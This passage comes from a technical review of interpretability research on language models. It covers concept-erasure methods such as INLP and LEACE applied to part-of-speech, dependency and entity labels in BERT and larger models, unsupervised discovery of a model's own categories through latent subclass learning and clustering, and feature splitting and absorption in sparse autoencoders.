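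The results for phrase boundaries support the objection to probing. A linear probe could find the boundaries with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, but removing them from the last layer did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six label sets, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

Removing entity types lowered performance by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the control. About 86 per cent of the words in the data belong to no entity, so this average is a poor measure of the effect on names, dates or sums of money.

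### Why finer tags removed so much more

Removing the 45 fine part-of-speech tags left BERT's accuracy 49.6 points lower than removing the 12 coarse ones. The choice of tags may not explain the whole gap, because the two runs also differed in other ways.

Erasing the 45 fine tags took 13 rounds, while erasing the 12 coarse tags took 22. Each round deletes one direction per class, so erasing the fine tags still removed more directions, 585 (13 × 45) against 264 (22 × 12). In the controls, deleting 585 random directions left accuracy 33 points lower than deleting 264. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the apparent effect of finer tagging could come from deleting more of the representation, regardless of what it encoded.

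Most of those deletions were unnecessary, since LEACE would need to delete at most 44 directions for the fine tags and 11 for the coarse ones. INLP needs many more because, as *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) explains, examples well inside each class have no influence on its probes. Deleting a probe's direction can therefore leave the class averages different, and the next probe detects that difference.

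Erasing a label can take more directions than reading it. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, compressed BERT's last layer to 10 dimensions and trained a small neural network to predict 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags from them. It reached 85 per cent accuracy, within five points of the best score with any number of dimensions. But other directions can hold the same information, and erasing the label requires removing every copy.

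A fairer test of granularity would use a single-pass eraser, as Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) did in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They repeated the experiment for dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags, using INLP and two single-pass methods, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection takes the average representation of each class, subtracts the average of all other words, and deletes the resulting directions together. Like LEACE, it makes the class averages equal and so blocks the same linear probes, but it does not minimize the size of the edit.

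| Word-prediction accuracy (%) | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random directions, as many as for INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random directions, as many as for LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With LEACE, removing the fine tags still reduced accuracy more than removing the coarse ones, by 23 points compared with 4. The random controls reduced it by less than half a point. The gap between fine and coarse was 19 points, down from 50 in the original study. Results for masked words were similar, with accuracy falling from 57.0 per cent to 37.6 when LEACE removed the fine tags and to 50.4 when it removed the coarse ones.

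The likely reason is that the fine tags cover distinctions that BERT needs to predict the exact word. Erasing the coarse tags can leave "dog" and "dogs" as far apart as before, whereas erasing the fine tags makes the average representations of singular and plural nouns match. Consistent with this, Hernandez and Andreas found that in many layers, though not all, the dimensions that distinguish one kind of noun from another form a smaller space inside the one that encodes all the tags.

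The number of classes matters less than what they distinguish. There are 41 dependency labels and 45 fine tags, but removing the dependency labels with LEACE lowered performance by only 7 points. The earlier INLP results didn't show this, because INLP deleted almost everything in both cases and made dependency labels look like the most important property.

Two of the original conclusions therefore stand, though the effects are smaller. BERT's word prediction depends on part of speech, and it depends more on fine distinctions than on coarse ones. The original evidence for the fine tags is less secure, however. INLP removed 765 directions for them in the re-run, up from 585, and deleting 765 random directions did more harm than deleting those selected by INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link for the fine tags.

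However, that control may have been unfair to INLP. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions hardly ever duplicate one another, so deleting 765 of them leaves about three dimensions. INLP's directions overlapped a good deal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured 739 independent dimensions in the representations before INLP and found that it removed 617, leaving about 122. (These figures are approximate, since the same measurement found that mean projection added 17 dimensions for the coarse tags, which no projection can do.) The control thus deleted more dimensions than INLP did, and the original study's control probably had the same flaw to a lesser degree.

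The choice of eraser still matters among the single-pass methods. Mean projection did 5.6 points more damage than LEACE on the fine tags, although both used the same labels and block the same probes. Some of mean projection's damage therefore comes from how it edits the representations. Even LEACE's 23 points of damage may include some loss of information that correlates with the tags.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to re-run the tests on entity types and phrase boundaries. They expected little from re-running them because, they said, INLP had given no clear results for either. That is true of phrase boundaries, but removing entity types had reduced accuracy by 9.4 points more than the control did. The entity result still rests on INLP alone, which removed 133 directions, whereas LEACE would need to remove at most 18.

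### Which words suffer

Averages over all words hide large differences between tags. Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse part-of-speech tags from the model's representations of masked words and scored each part of speech separately.

| Accuracy on masked words (%) | No removal | Random removal | INLP, coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
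| Conjunctions ("and", "or") | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Particles | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Pronouns | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 |
| Verbs | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Nouns | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| Numerals | 40.3 | 40.2 | 33.4 |

English has few determiners, so a determiner tag nearly identifies a missing word, but a noun tag still leaves thousands of candidates. To choose among them, the model must rely on the topic of the sentence, which the tags do not cover. Without the tags, BERT often put content words where grammatical ones belonged. In some sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 with the tags.

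Evaluating the removal only on nouns would therefore make it seem almost harmless. It would also overstate the role of the labels, because removing random directions accounts for nearly half of the loss on nouns.

Elazar and colleagues also erased one tag at a time, running 60 rounds of INLP on each two-way label, such as "noun" against "everything else". They measured accuracy over all masked words. Removing the determiner distinction reduced accuracy from 57.0 to 51.0 per cent. Removing the noun distinction reduced it only to 55.8 per cent, barely below the 56.1 to 56.5 per cent of the random controls. Nouns are more common than determiners in English, so word frequency does not explain the difference. Erasing a two-way label also leaves most of the grammar in place. For example, erasing the "noun" label leaves the difference between determiners and verbs.

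The 2025 re-run found the same contrast with LEACE. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points, while accuracy on nouns and verbs hardly changed. Accuracy on particles did not fall with either single-pass method, though it had fallen by 44 points with INLP. But the scores for particles and conjunctions probably come from very few words. The percentages for particles would fit a sample of nine, and those for conjunctions a sample of five.

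### Giving the label back

To check for over-removal, Elazar and colleagues restored the label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each erased representation, with a different set for each tag, and retraining the output layer to use them. If the missing label caused the damage, accuracy should recover.

Retraining BERT with the erased labels given back mostly restored its accuracy, to 97.3 per cent for coarse tags, 96.1 for entity types and 92.7 for fine tags, but only to 73.8 for dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues found that retraining and the extra label raise even an undamaged BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, from 94.1 per cent to about 97 or 98, so the higher figure is the right comparison. By that standard the fine tags fell about five points short, so INLP had removed something else as well. In the re-run, giving the fine tags back restored accuracy to 96.8 per cent after LEACE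 or mean projection, compared with 92.2 after INLP.

Full recovery is limited evidence that an intervention removed only the label, because a retrained output layer can learn to work around damage that the original layer could not. With the coarse tags in the re-run, INLP had lowered accuracy by 21 points and LEACE by only 4. Both methods removed the linear tag information, so most of INLP's damage cannot have come from that loss. Yet giving the tags back restored accuracy to 96.6 per cent after INLP and 96.8 after LEACE. A model can therefore pass this test after losing much more than the label, although the test can catch severe damage, as it did with the dependency labels.

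### Tags that come back in later layers

Those experiments erased labels just before BERT's output. When labels are erased earlier, the remaining layers can rebuild them. Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags at one layer and trained new probes on later layers. When the input words were unmasked, removal at any of the first seven layers reduced the probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal at later layers.

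For masked words, by contrast, probes on later layers scored between 32.7 and 42.1 per cent after removal at the second layer, not far above the 31.8 per cent from always guessing the most common tag. Elazar and colleagues did not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that a visible word's identity usually indicates its part of speech, so later layers can recover the tag from it. They have much less information to use when the word is masked.

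*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats such recovery as evidence that BERT encodes these properties at least partly nonlinearly, because INLP would have left nothing to recover from a purely linear encoding. This inference is reasonable for a single representation, but BERT's layers also combine information from different words. The eraser is fitted to each word's own tag, so a neighbouring word's representation may still contain clues to that tag, even in linear form, and a later layer can copy them back. Elazar and colleagues also left the special markers at the start and end of each text untouched, which gave later layers another possible source of clues.

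Recovery makes it harder to find the layer where a model uses a label. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 coarse tags from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP, which deleted 360 directions in 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable, did the most damage at layer 6. Someone using only INLP would have placed the main use of the tags five layers too early.

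To prevent recovery, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each erasure changes what the next layer receives, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on representations already changed by the earlier ones. They tested two families of larger models, LLaMA and Pythia, and measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where lower is better. Scrubbing raised the figure from 0.62 to 1.96 for the largest LLaMA model, which has 30 billion parameters, while removing random directions at every layer left it at 0.62. The largest Pythia model went from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting text only from how common each word or word fragment is.

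These results extend the main finding about part of speech beyond BERT, but the size of the effect again depends on the eraser. An older method, which also equalizes the class averages but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised the 30-billion-parameter model's figure to 3.16. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the importance of part of speech if they had used only this method.

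Some researchers replace a label's value instead of erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using a narrower label, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After a complete removal, a separately trained probe should assign the two values equal probability. INLP scored 0.33 for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that used the same INLP probes to push each representation towards the opposite value scored 1.00, and it disturbed another property, whether a nearby noun is singular or plural, only slightly more than INLP did.

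Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of removal itself. Models ordinarily represent plural subjects, but "the boy" has no version that is neither singular nor plural. The probe was trained on real sentences, so it may give a confident answer about an erased representation simply because its training included none. In that case, the low score partly reflects the probe's training and not only what INLP left behind.

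### Label erasure in newer models

Recent studies have applied similar methods to much larger models, though none of those described here repeats the comparison of coarse and fine tags. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) provides the clearest example of labels that leave out some categories. It reports fitting LEACE to 12 language labels in three models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The erasure clearly reduced a classifier's ability to tell those 12 languages apart, but the classifier remained almost 100 per cent accurate for six languages outside the label set. The six included German, Dutch and Ukrainian, even though their close relatives English and Russian were among the 12.

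Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used much finer grammatical labels than the 45 tags. They labelled each short sentence with its whole sequence of fine tags, so that "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share a label. They then averaged the representations of other sentences with the same tag sequence and removed the component along that average from the sentence's own representation. In the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, this reduced a linear probe's best accuracy at identifying the tag sequence from 85 to 10 per cent. Using the average for a randomly chosen sequence reduced it only to 81 per cent.

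The effect of removing syntax on meaning depended on the measure. The model's representations became slightly better for matching a sentence to its paraphrase, with the right one among the top three candidates 90 per cent of the time, up from 85. But a broader measure, which compares the neighbours of each sentence with those of its paraphrase, fell significantly in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax may also remove information about which noun goes with which verb. They did not test how the removal affects the text a model writes, so their probe results don't show what information the model uses.

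Even very detailed grammatical labels can miss distinctions that a model represents. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) examined 13 models with probes trained on Universal Dependencies, the standard scheme behind the dependency labels above. They compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she see him eat?" The scheme places the subject of the second verb one step from that verb in all three, but the distances measured with the probes differed. In most layers of every model, the subject and verb were closer together in "he ate" than in "see him eat", and further apart in "him to eat".

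The differences were modest, about 5 to 20 per cent of the usual distance, but they fit a theory of grammar that divides clauses into units that Universal Dependencies does not mark. Chen and Chin did not erase anything, but an eraser fitted to the standard labels would not be guaranteed to remove this distinction, because those labels have no class for it. Swapping the main verb's representation between sentence types changed the distances in later layers. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models use the distinction when generating text.

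## Studies that let a model reveal its own categories

An eraser fitted to existing labels provides information only about those labels. Researchers need other methods to find out how a model's representations group words when nobody supplies the fine-grained labels. Later work followed the pattern of two studies of BERT and other models from the same period, one using a modified probe and the other using clustering.

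### Latent subclass learning

An ordinary probe for entity types sees the right answer for every training example, and with enough examples it may pick up even a faint trace of the label. Michael and colleagues therefore gave their probe only a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, but made it answer by way of 32 unnamed classes. They call this *latent subclass learning*:

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · x))

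Here x is the probe's input, computed from the phrase's representation, wᵢ is the weight vector of class i, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). If sᵢ stands for exp(wᵢ · x), this simplifies to

P(yes | x) = (s₁ + … + s₃₂) / (1 + s₁ + … + s₃₂)

This classifier has 33 classes, and the score for "not an entity" is fixed at 1. Training uses only the total score of the other 32, and each phrase then goes to the one with the highest score. The yes-or-no labels don't reward putting "Tuesday" and "March" in the same class. If dates end up together anyway, the representations probably made that grouping easy to find.

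Nothing so far stops the probe from putting every entity into one class. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training loss. Let C(x) be the probabilities that the probe gives the 32 classes for phrase x, and let H be entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 32 when all classes have equal shares. The added terms are

α × (log 32 − H(average of C(x))) + β × (average of H(C(x)))

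The α term penalises the probe for using few classes across a batch of phrases. The β term penalises it for spreading a single phrase over many classes. Each fails without the other, as tests on BERT's named entities showed:

| Terms added | Classes in use (effective number) | Classes in contention per phrase | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| α only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 |
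| β only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 |

The probe spread nearly every phrase over all 32 classes with only the α term, and put everything in one class with only the β term. When α and β are equal, as in the main experiments, the two terms together maximise the information that the class carries about the phrase. Using both terms lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no task from 96 to 88 per cent.

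The last column is the B-cubed F1 score. For each phrase, precision is the share of its induced class that has the same human label, and recall is the share of phrases with that label that are in the same class. Merging two labels lowers precision, and splitting one label lowers recall. F1 combines the averages of the two. Michael and colleagues also calculated whether each pair of labels fell into the same class more often than expected by chance.

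ELMo formed a clear class for people, with an F1 of 0.81. BERT scored 0.48 because it grouped people with nationalities and places such as countries and cities. BERT did better on dates, scoring 0.70 to ELMo's 0.38. Neither model formed a class for events, laws or languages, which all scored 0.03 or less. Both separated small numbers from large ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack a person class because it breaks rare words, including many names, into pieces.

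The same kind of probe scored 0.87 on BERT when trained on the human labels, compared with 0.48 for the induced classes. A probe can therefore read most entity types from BERT when it is trained with labels, even though BERT's representations do not fall into those types without them. A successful probe is weak evidence that a label matches one of the model's own categories.

Sometimes the induced classes were finer than the labels. For semantic roles, which mark who did what to whom, the effective number of classes was 8.7 in the human scheme, 18.7 in BERT's representations and 22.4 in ELMo's. The extra classes mostly split the main roles, which is reasonable because the scheme's numbered roles mean different things with different verbs.

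Michael and colleagues describe the method as having high specificity but low power. A familiar category that emerges is very likely prominent in the representations, but the model may also have familiar categories that do not emerge.

### Clustering BERT's last layer

Dalvi and colleagues did not use even the yes-or-no task. They ran news sentences through BERT and kept about 210,000 words in context, excluding grammatical words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. Their algorithm began with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose union added least to the variance within clusters, until 1,000 clusters remained.

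A cluster matched a human label if at least 90 per cent of its words carried that label. Classifiers trained on hand-labelled text assigned the grammatical and semantic labels.

| Human labels | Last-layer clusters that match (%) |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 30 |
| Capitalisation | 23 |
| Semantic tags (person, month and so on) | 10 |
| Phrase types | 6 |
| Categories from WordNet, a lexical database | 4 |
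| First word of the sentence | 3.5 |

Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones raised the share of clusters that matched a tag to 50 per cent. For example, one cluster mixed several verb forms, so it matched none of the fine verb tags but did match the broad tag "verb".

Even the 30 per cent overstates the agreement, because the rule only requires most of the words in a cluster to carry the tag. A cluster of German surnames counts as a match for "proper noun", although it covers only a tiny part of that category.

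Dalvi and colleagues also asked annotators to examine 279 randomly chosen clusters. The annotators judged 87 per cent meaningful and gave them 174 different labels, 152 of them semantic. Many clusters needed several labels. For example, one consists of capitalised proper nouns that are surnames of German origin, and another of first names that begin a sentence. About thirty of the annotated clusters hold some kind of personal name, including actors, footballers and characters from *Game of Thrones*. About a dozen hold numbers, such as baseball scores, cricket scores and spelled-out numbers below a hundred.

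The 87 per cent figure may be too high. Annotators could accept any similarity in meaning, grammar or spelling, and people can often find something in common among arbitrary words, so a comparison with random groups would have been useful. Agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this compares each annotator with a final answer that their own judgement helped to determine. Of 187 clusters, 142 still formed a meaningful group when combined with their nearest neighbour in the hierarchy, which is better evidence of structure. For example, BERT separates percentages from sums of money, but the two are neighbours and together form a meaningful group.

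Dalvi and colleagues used these annotations to build BERT ConceptNet, a dataset of nearly a million labelled words. They first tried assigning each new word to the cluster with the nearest average, but this worked badly because the clusters had irregular shapes. They then used a trained classifier and kept only its most confident assignments. The classifier was right 75 per cent of the time on held-out words. The irregular shapes also matter for erasure, because LEACE relies on averages too.

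In a small preliminary experiment with the dataset, a classifier needed 74 of BERT's neurons to identify the general label "person", but only 19 to identify a narrower category, Muslim names. This may be because "person" is a collection of narrower categories, although a narrower category may also be easier to identify.

### Why match rates range from 30 to 87 per cent

A later study seems to contradict the 30 per cent figure. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87 per cent of BERT's last-layer clusters match a single part-of-speech tag. The figures for the related models RoBERTa and XLM-R were 83 and 86 per cent. Both studies used the same clustering algorithm and the same 90 per cent rule.

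However, Yu and colleagues measured their match rate in models they had first fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, not in ordinary BERT. The last layer of such a model feeds directly into the tagger, so training pushes words with the same tag together. Yu and colleagues therefore expected a high match rate and used it to check that their clustering worked.

The two studies also used different texts, different rules for selecting words, and different numbers of clusters (600 and 1,000). Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues had already tested the effect of fine-tuning in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022). They ran the same text through ordinary and fine-tuned versions of BERT and clustered the resulting representations with the same procedure. In ordinary BERT, at most 23 per cent of clusters matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging,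 close to 84 per cent did. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, the figure fell below 5 per cent in the final layers. The patterns held for other numbers of clusters and for looser and stricter matching rules, so fine-tuning explains most of the gap between 30 and 87 per cent.

The label set also affects the match rate. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) clustered the last layer of CodeBERT, a model trained on program code, and compared the clusters with syntax tags from a code parser. In the model without fine-tuning, 94 per cent of the clusters matched a tag.

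| Study | Model | Fine-tuned for | Clusters | Words that must share a tag (%) | Clusters that match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | BERT | – | 1,000 | 90 | 30 |
| Durrani and colleagues | BERT | – | 600 | 95 | 23 at most |
| Durrani and colleagues | BERT | Parts of speech | 600 | 95 | about 84 |
| Yu and colleagues | BERT | Parts of speech | 600 | 90 | 87 |
| Sharma and colleagues | CodeBERT | – | 350 | 90 | 94 |

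The code result probably reflects the strict grammar of programming languages, in which many symbols and keywords can play only one or two roles. Although 94 per cent of CodeBERT's clusters matched a tag, the 328 matching clusters covered only 36 tags, an average of nine clusters per tag, and half of the tags had no matching cluster. A match rate can therefore be high even when a model's clusters are much finer than some tags and do not correspond to others.

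The labels used to fit an eraser suit a particular version of a model. Labels that fit the last layer of ordinary BERT may fit badly after fine-tuning for another task.

### Categories in newer models

Early clustering studies were small partly because their algorithm compares every word with every other. Clustering 200,000 BERT representations took about 400 gigabytes of memory. Newer methods need less memory, and researchers have applied them to larger models.

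*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) looked for clusters, or dense regions, in the representations of models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia text. Unlike the BERT studies, it let tokens remain outside every cluster. Typically about 45 per cent of tokens belonged to a cluster, and the share fell from around 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. Some of the rest may belong to categories too rare in the sample to form a cluster. Others may vary continuously, in which case no list of categories would describe them well.

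A language model then sorted the clusters by type. In Llama 3.1, about 46 per cent were semantic, 45 per cent syntactic and 9 per cent a mixture. In the Qwen3 model of similar size, 53 per cent were syntactic and 40 per cent semantic. Mixed clusters became more common in later layers of both models, which fits the BERT finding that one cluster often combines several properties. Versions of Llama 3.1 had separate clusters for first names and last names, much as BERT did. But a language model also supplied these cluster labels, and Specht and colleagues treat them as hypotheses.

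Specht and colleagues compared the groupings in two models by checking whether pairs of tokens that belong together in one also belong together in the other. Qwen models of different sizes agreed well, but Llama and Qwen agreed much less. General training to follow instructions changed Llama's groupings only moderately, whereas fine-tuning BERT on a single task had replaced most of the categories in its last layers. A label set that suits one model may therefore fit that model after ordinary post-training better than it fits another company's model.

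Larger models do not necessarily match human categories more closely. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forms clear clusters for categories such as animals and food, and separates natural things from man-made ones. But in the comparison by Shani and colleagues, a version of BERT with 340 million parameters scored 0.60 for agreement with human categories, equaling or exceeding the scores of models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues set the number of clusters equal to the number of human categories, so their test could not show whether finer or coarser categories would fit the models' representations better.

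With all these methods, someone still has to choose how fine the categories will be. Latent subclass learning requires choosing the number of classes and the weights of the entropy terms, and clustering requires choosing when to stop merging. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that lets one word belong to several groups and merges two groups if they share at least 90 per cent of their combined members. Raising that threshold produces more and finer categories. Sparse autoencoders, which also find categories without labels, require choosing the size of the dictionary. None of these methods gives a single correct list of a model's categories, but a distinction that appears at several settings is better evidence of the model's own categories than one that appears at only one.

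### Prominent categories and used categories

Latent subclass learning and clustering show which distinctions are prominent in a model's representations, but they cannot show which ones the model uses. A distinction can be prominent without being used. For example, "Amnesic Probing" found that removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's representations did not worsen its word prediction.

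Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether RoBERTa uses the clusters that its representations form. For each input, they found the most relevant cluster, averaged its representations and subtracted that average from the representation that RoBERTa uses to classify the text. This changed 44 per cent of its sentiment predictions, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 0.14 per cent. But they had fine-tuned RoBERTa for sentiment, and 95 per cent of its last-layer clusters each came almost entirely from texts of one sentiment, so subtracting a cluster's average was close to subtracting the predicted sentiment itself. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, the same method changed only 9 per cent of predictions.

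Removing a learned concept changed a model's confidence much less when the model had not been fine-tuned for the task. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to assign each representation to one entry in a learned list of concepts. They then removed the direction of the assigned concept and measured the change in the model's confidence. Across three classification tasks, the average change was 0.47 to 0.73 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. For the two models that were only prompted, it was 0.09 to 0.20 (Qwen2.5) and 0.03 to 0.12 (Llama 2). The prompted models may rely less on these concepts, or they may also store the same information along other directions. Either way, finding a category in a current language model is only weak evidence that removing it will change what the model does.

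### What erasing "person" or "number" would miss

None of these studies erased "person" or "number" as a whole, so we have to infer what that erasure would miss, using the groupings they found and the algebra of linear erasure.

Fitting LEACE to the label "person" against everything else in BERT's last layer would remove one direction. About thirty of the 279 annotated clusters held personal names, which suggests around a hundred among all 1,000. One direction cannot capture all the differences among a hundred clusters, so most of those differences would remain. Probes could probably still separate actors from footballers, or German surnames from Arabic ones.

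The choice of categories could affect privacy. Dalvi and colleagues found the name "Musa" in a cluster of names from the Arab region, although nothing in the sentence indicated where the person came from. Erasing the category "person" to hide whom a text is about could leave such inferences about origin intact. Removing them would require a label set with classes for origin.

Erasing "person" could also damage other categories, depending on which examples serve as the contrast. Suppose a model groups people with places, as BERT did in the latent-subclass study. In a made-up example with two numbers per representation, ordinary words are at (0, 0), places at (2, 0) and people at (2, 1). The eraser removes the difference between the average for people and the average for the contrast.

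| | Before | Contrast: ordinary words | Contrast: places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Places | (2, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) | (2, 0) |
| People | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Using ordinary words as the contrast makes people indistinguishable from ordinary words, but it also removes more than half of the distance between places and ordinary words. Using places as the contrast leaves places intact, but people remain easy to tell from ordinary words. The first contrast would do much less harm to places in a model like ELMo, where people form a class of their own. The same label and the same examples of people can therefore cause over-removal in one model and not in another.

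"Number" raises similar problems. Percentages, sums of money, baseball scores, cricket scores and spelled-out numbers could all remain distinguishable from one another after erasure. The boundary of the category is also unclear. Annotators labeled a BERT cluster of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century years as time, but a year such as 1848 is a cardinal number under the standard part-of-speech tags. An eraser fitted to the tag would treat these years as numbers, while one fitted to the annotators' labels would treat them as non-numbers.

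The surviving distinctions are prominent, but the model may not use them, so how much they affect its output is unknown. A direct test would fit one eraser to "person" and another to the finer name clusters, then compare how well the model predicts words from each cluster after each erasure, with random removals as a control.

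## How sparse autoencoder latents fit human categories

Unlike clustering, a sparse autoencoder gives each latent its own direction, so anyone who finds a latent for "number" can switch it off immediately. This removes the concept cleanly only if the latent is active on every number and on little else. Training does not aim for this pattern of activation, and some of what it rewards makes the pattern less likely.

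### What the training objective rewards

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic SAE with three equations:

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here x is the representation, z is the list of activations, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The rows of W_E (the encoder) determine when each latent is active, and the columns of W_D (the decoder) are the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction x̂. A latent's encoder row and decoder column can differ, so its activity does not always show where its concept is present.

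The penalty adds up the activations instead of counting the active latents, because a count changes in jumps and gradient-based training cannot reduce it. SAEs of this kind usually keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making fewer latents active, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

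A low loss does not guarantee useful latents. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited size, which could rebuild every input perfectly with one active latent per input, but from which we would learn nothing about the model.

### Splitting and absorption

Latents are easier to compare with a human category when nobody disputes what belongs in it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the latents that best matched it.

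Sometimes a category had more than one latent, which is called *feature splitting*. In one SAE, "starts with L" had one latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Wider SAEs tend to split categories further. To find the latents for a category, Chanin and colleagues added latents to a small probe one at a time and counted each one that raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting like that in the "L" example is manageable because a person can easily recognise both latents and zero them together.

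*Feature absorption* is harder to spot. In another SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a test prompt, it was active on every S word except "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

On "short", latent 1085 carried the first-letter information in place of the main latent, 6510. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on an S word, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it on "short" harmed the model's spelling far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant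 effect.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption pays whenever one concept contains another. Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short", as two perpendicular directions of length 1. The representation of "sun" is f₁, and that of "short" is f₁ + f₂, because "short" also starts with S. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- Latent 1 has activation ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · x) and direction f₁.
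- Latent 2 has activation ReLU(f₂ · x) and direction f₂ + δf₁.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Rebuilt representation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 | 0 | f₁ | 1 |
| "short" | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ | 2 − δ |

The rebuilding is perfect for every δ, so only the penalty matters. If p₁₁ is the share of inputs that are "short" and p₁₀ the share that are other S words, the average penalty is

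p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1 is completely inactive on "short". (The proof lets latent 2's direction grow longer than 1. If its length has to stay at 1, the penalty for "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so absorption still pays.)

The proof compares only solutions of this form and does not show that training will find them, but training did find them in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, and showed the same absorption when one occurred only together with another.

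Absorption was partial when the data were less tidy. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 if the specific feature was also present. When the specific feature occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation dropped to 0.67. The conditions for absorption are common because many human categories are nested. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of pigs and mammals, and of red things and coloured things.

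### What zeroing a latent leaves in place

Suppose that absorption is complete and somebody zeroes one of the two latents. The arithmetic above gives the result:

| | Before | After zeroing "starts with S" | After zeroing "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | f₁ | 0 | f₁ |
| "short" | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 |

Zeroing the general latent has no effect on "short", because the latent was already inactive there, so the model can still compute that the word starts with S. Zeroing the specific latent removes too much, because it removes the first letter along with the word. With partial absorption at 0.22, zeroing the general latent would remove only about a fifth of the S direction from the affected words.

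An automated label would not reveal that the general latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", because "short" is not among the texts on which the latent is most active. By Jørgensen and Hansen's precision-and-recall check, the latent would look like a subcategory, but nobody would think to write down the category "words starting with S, except 'short' and some others".

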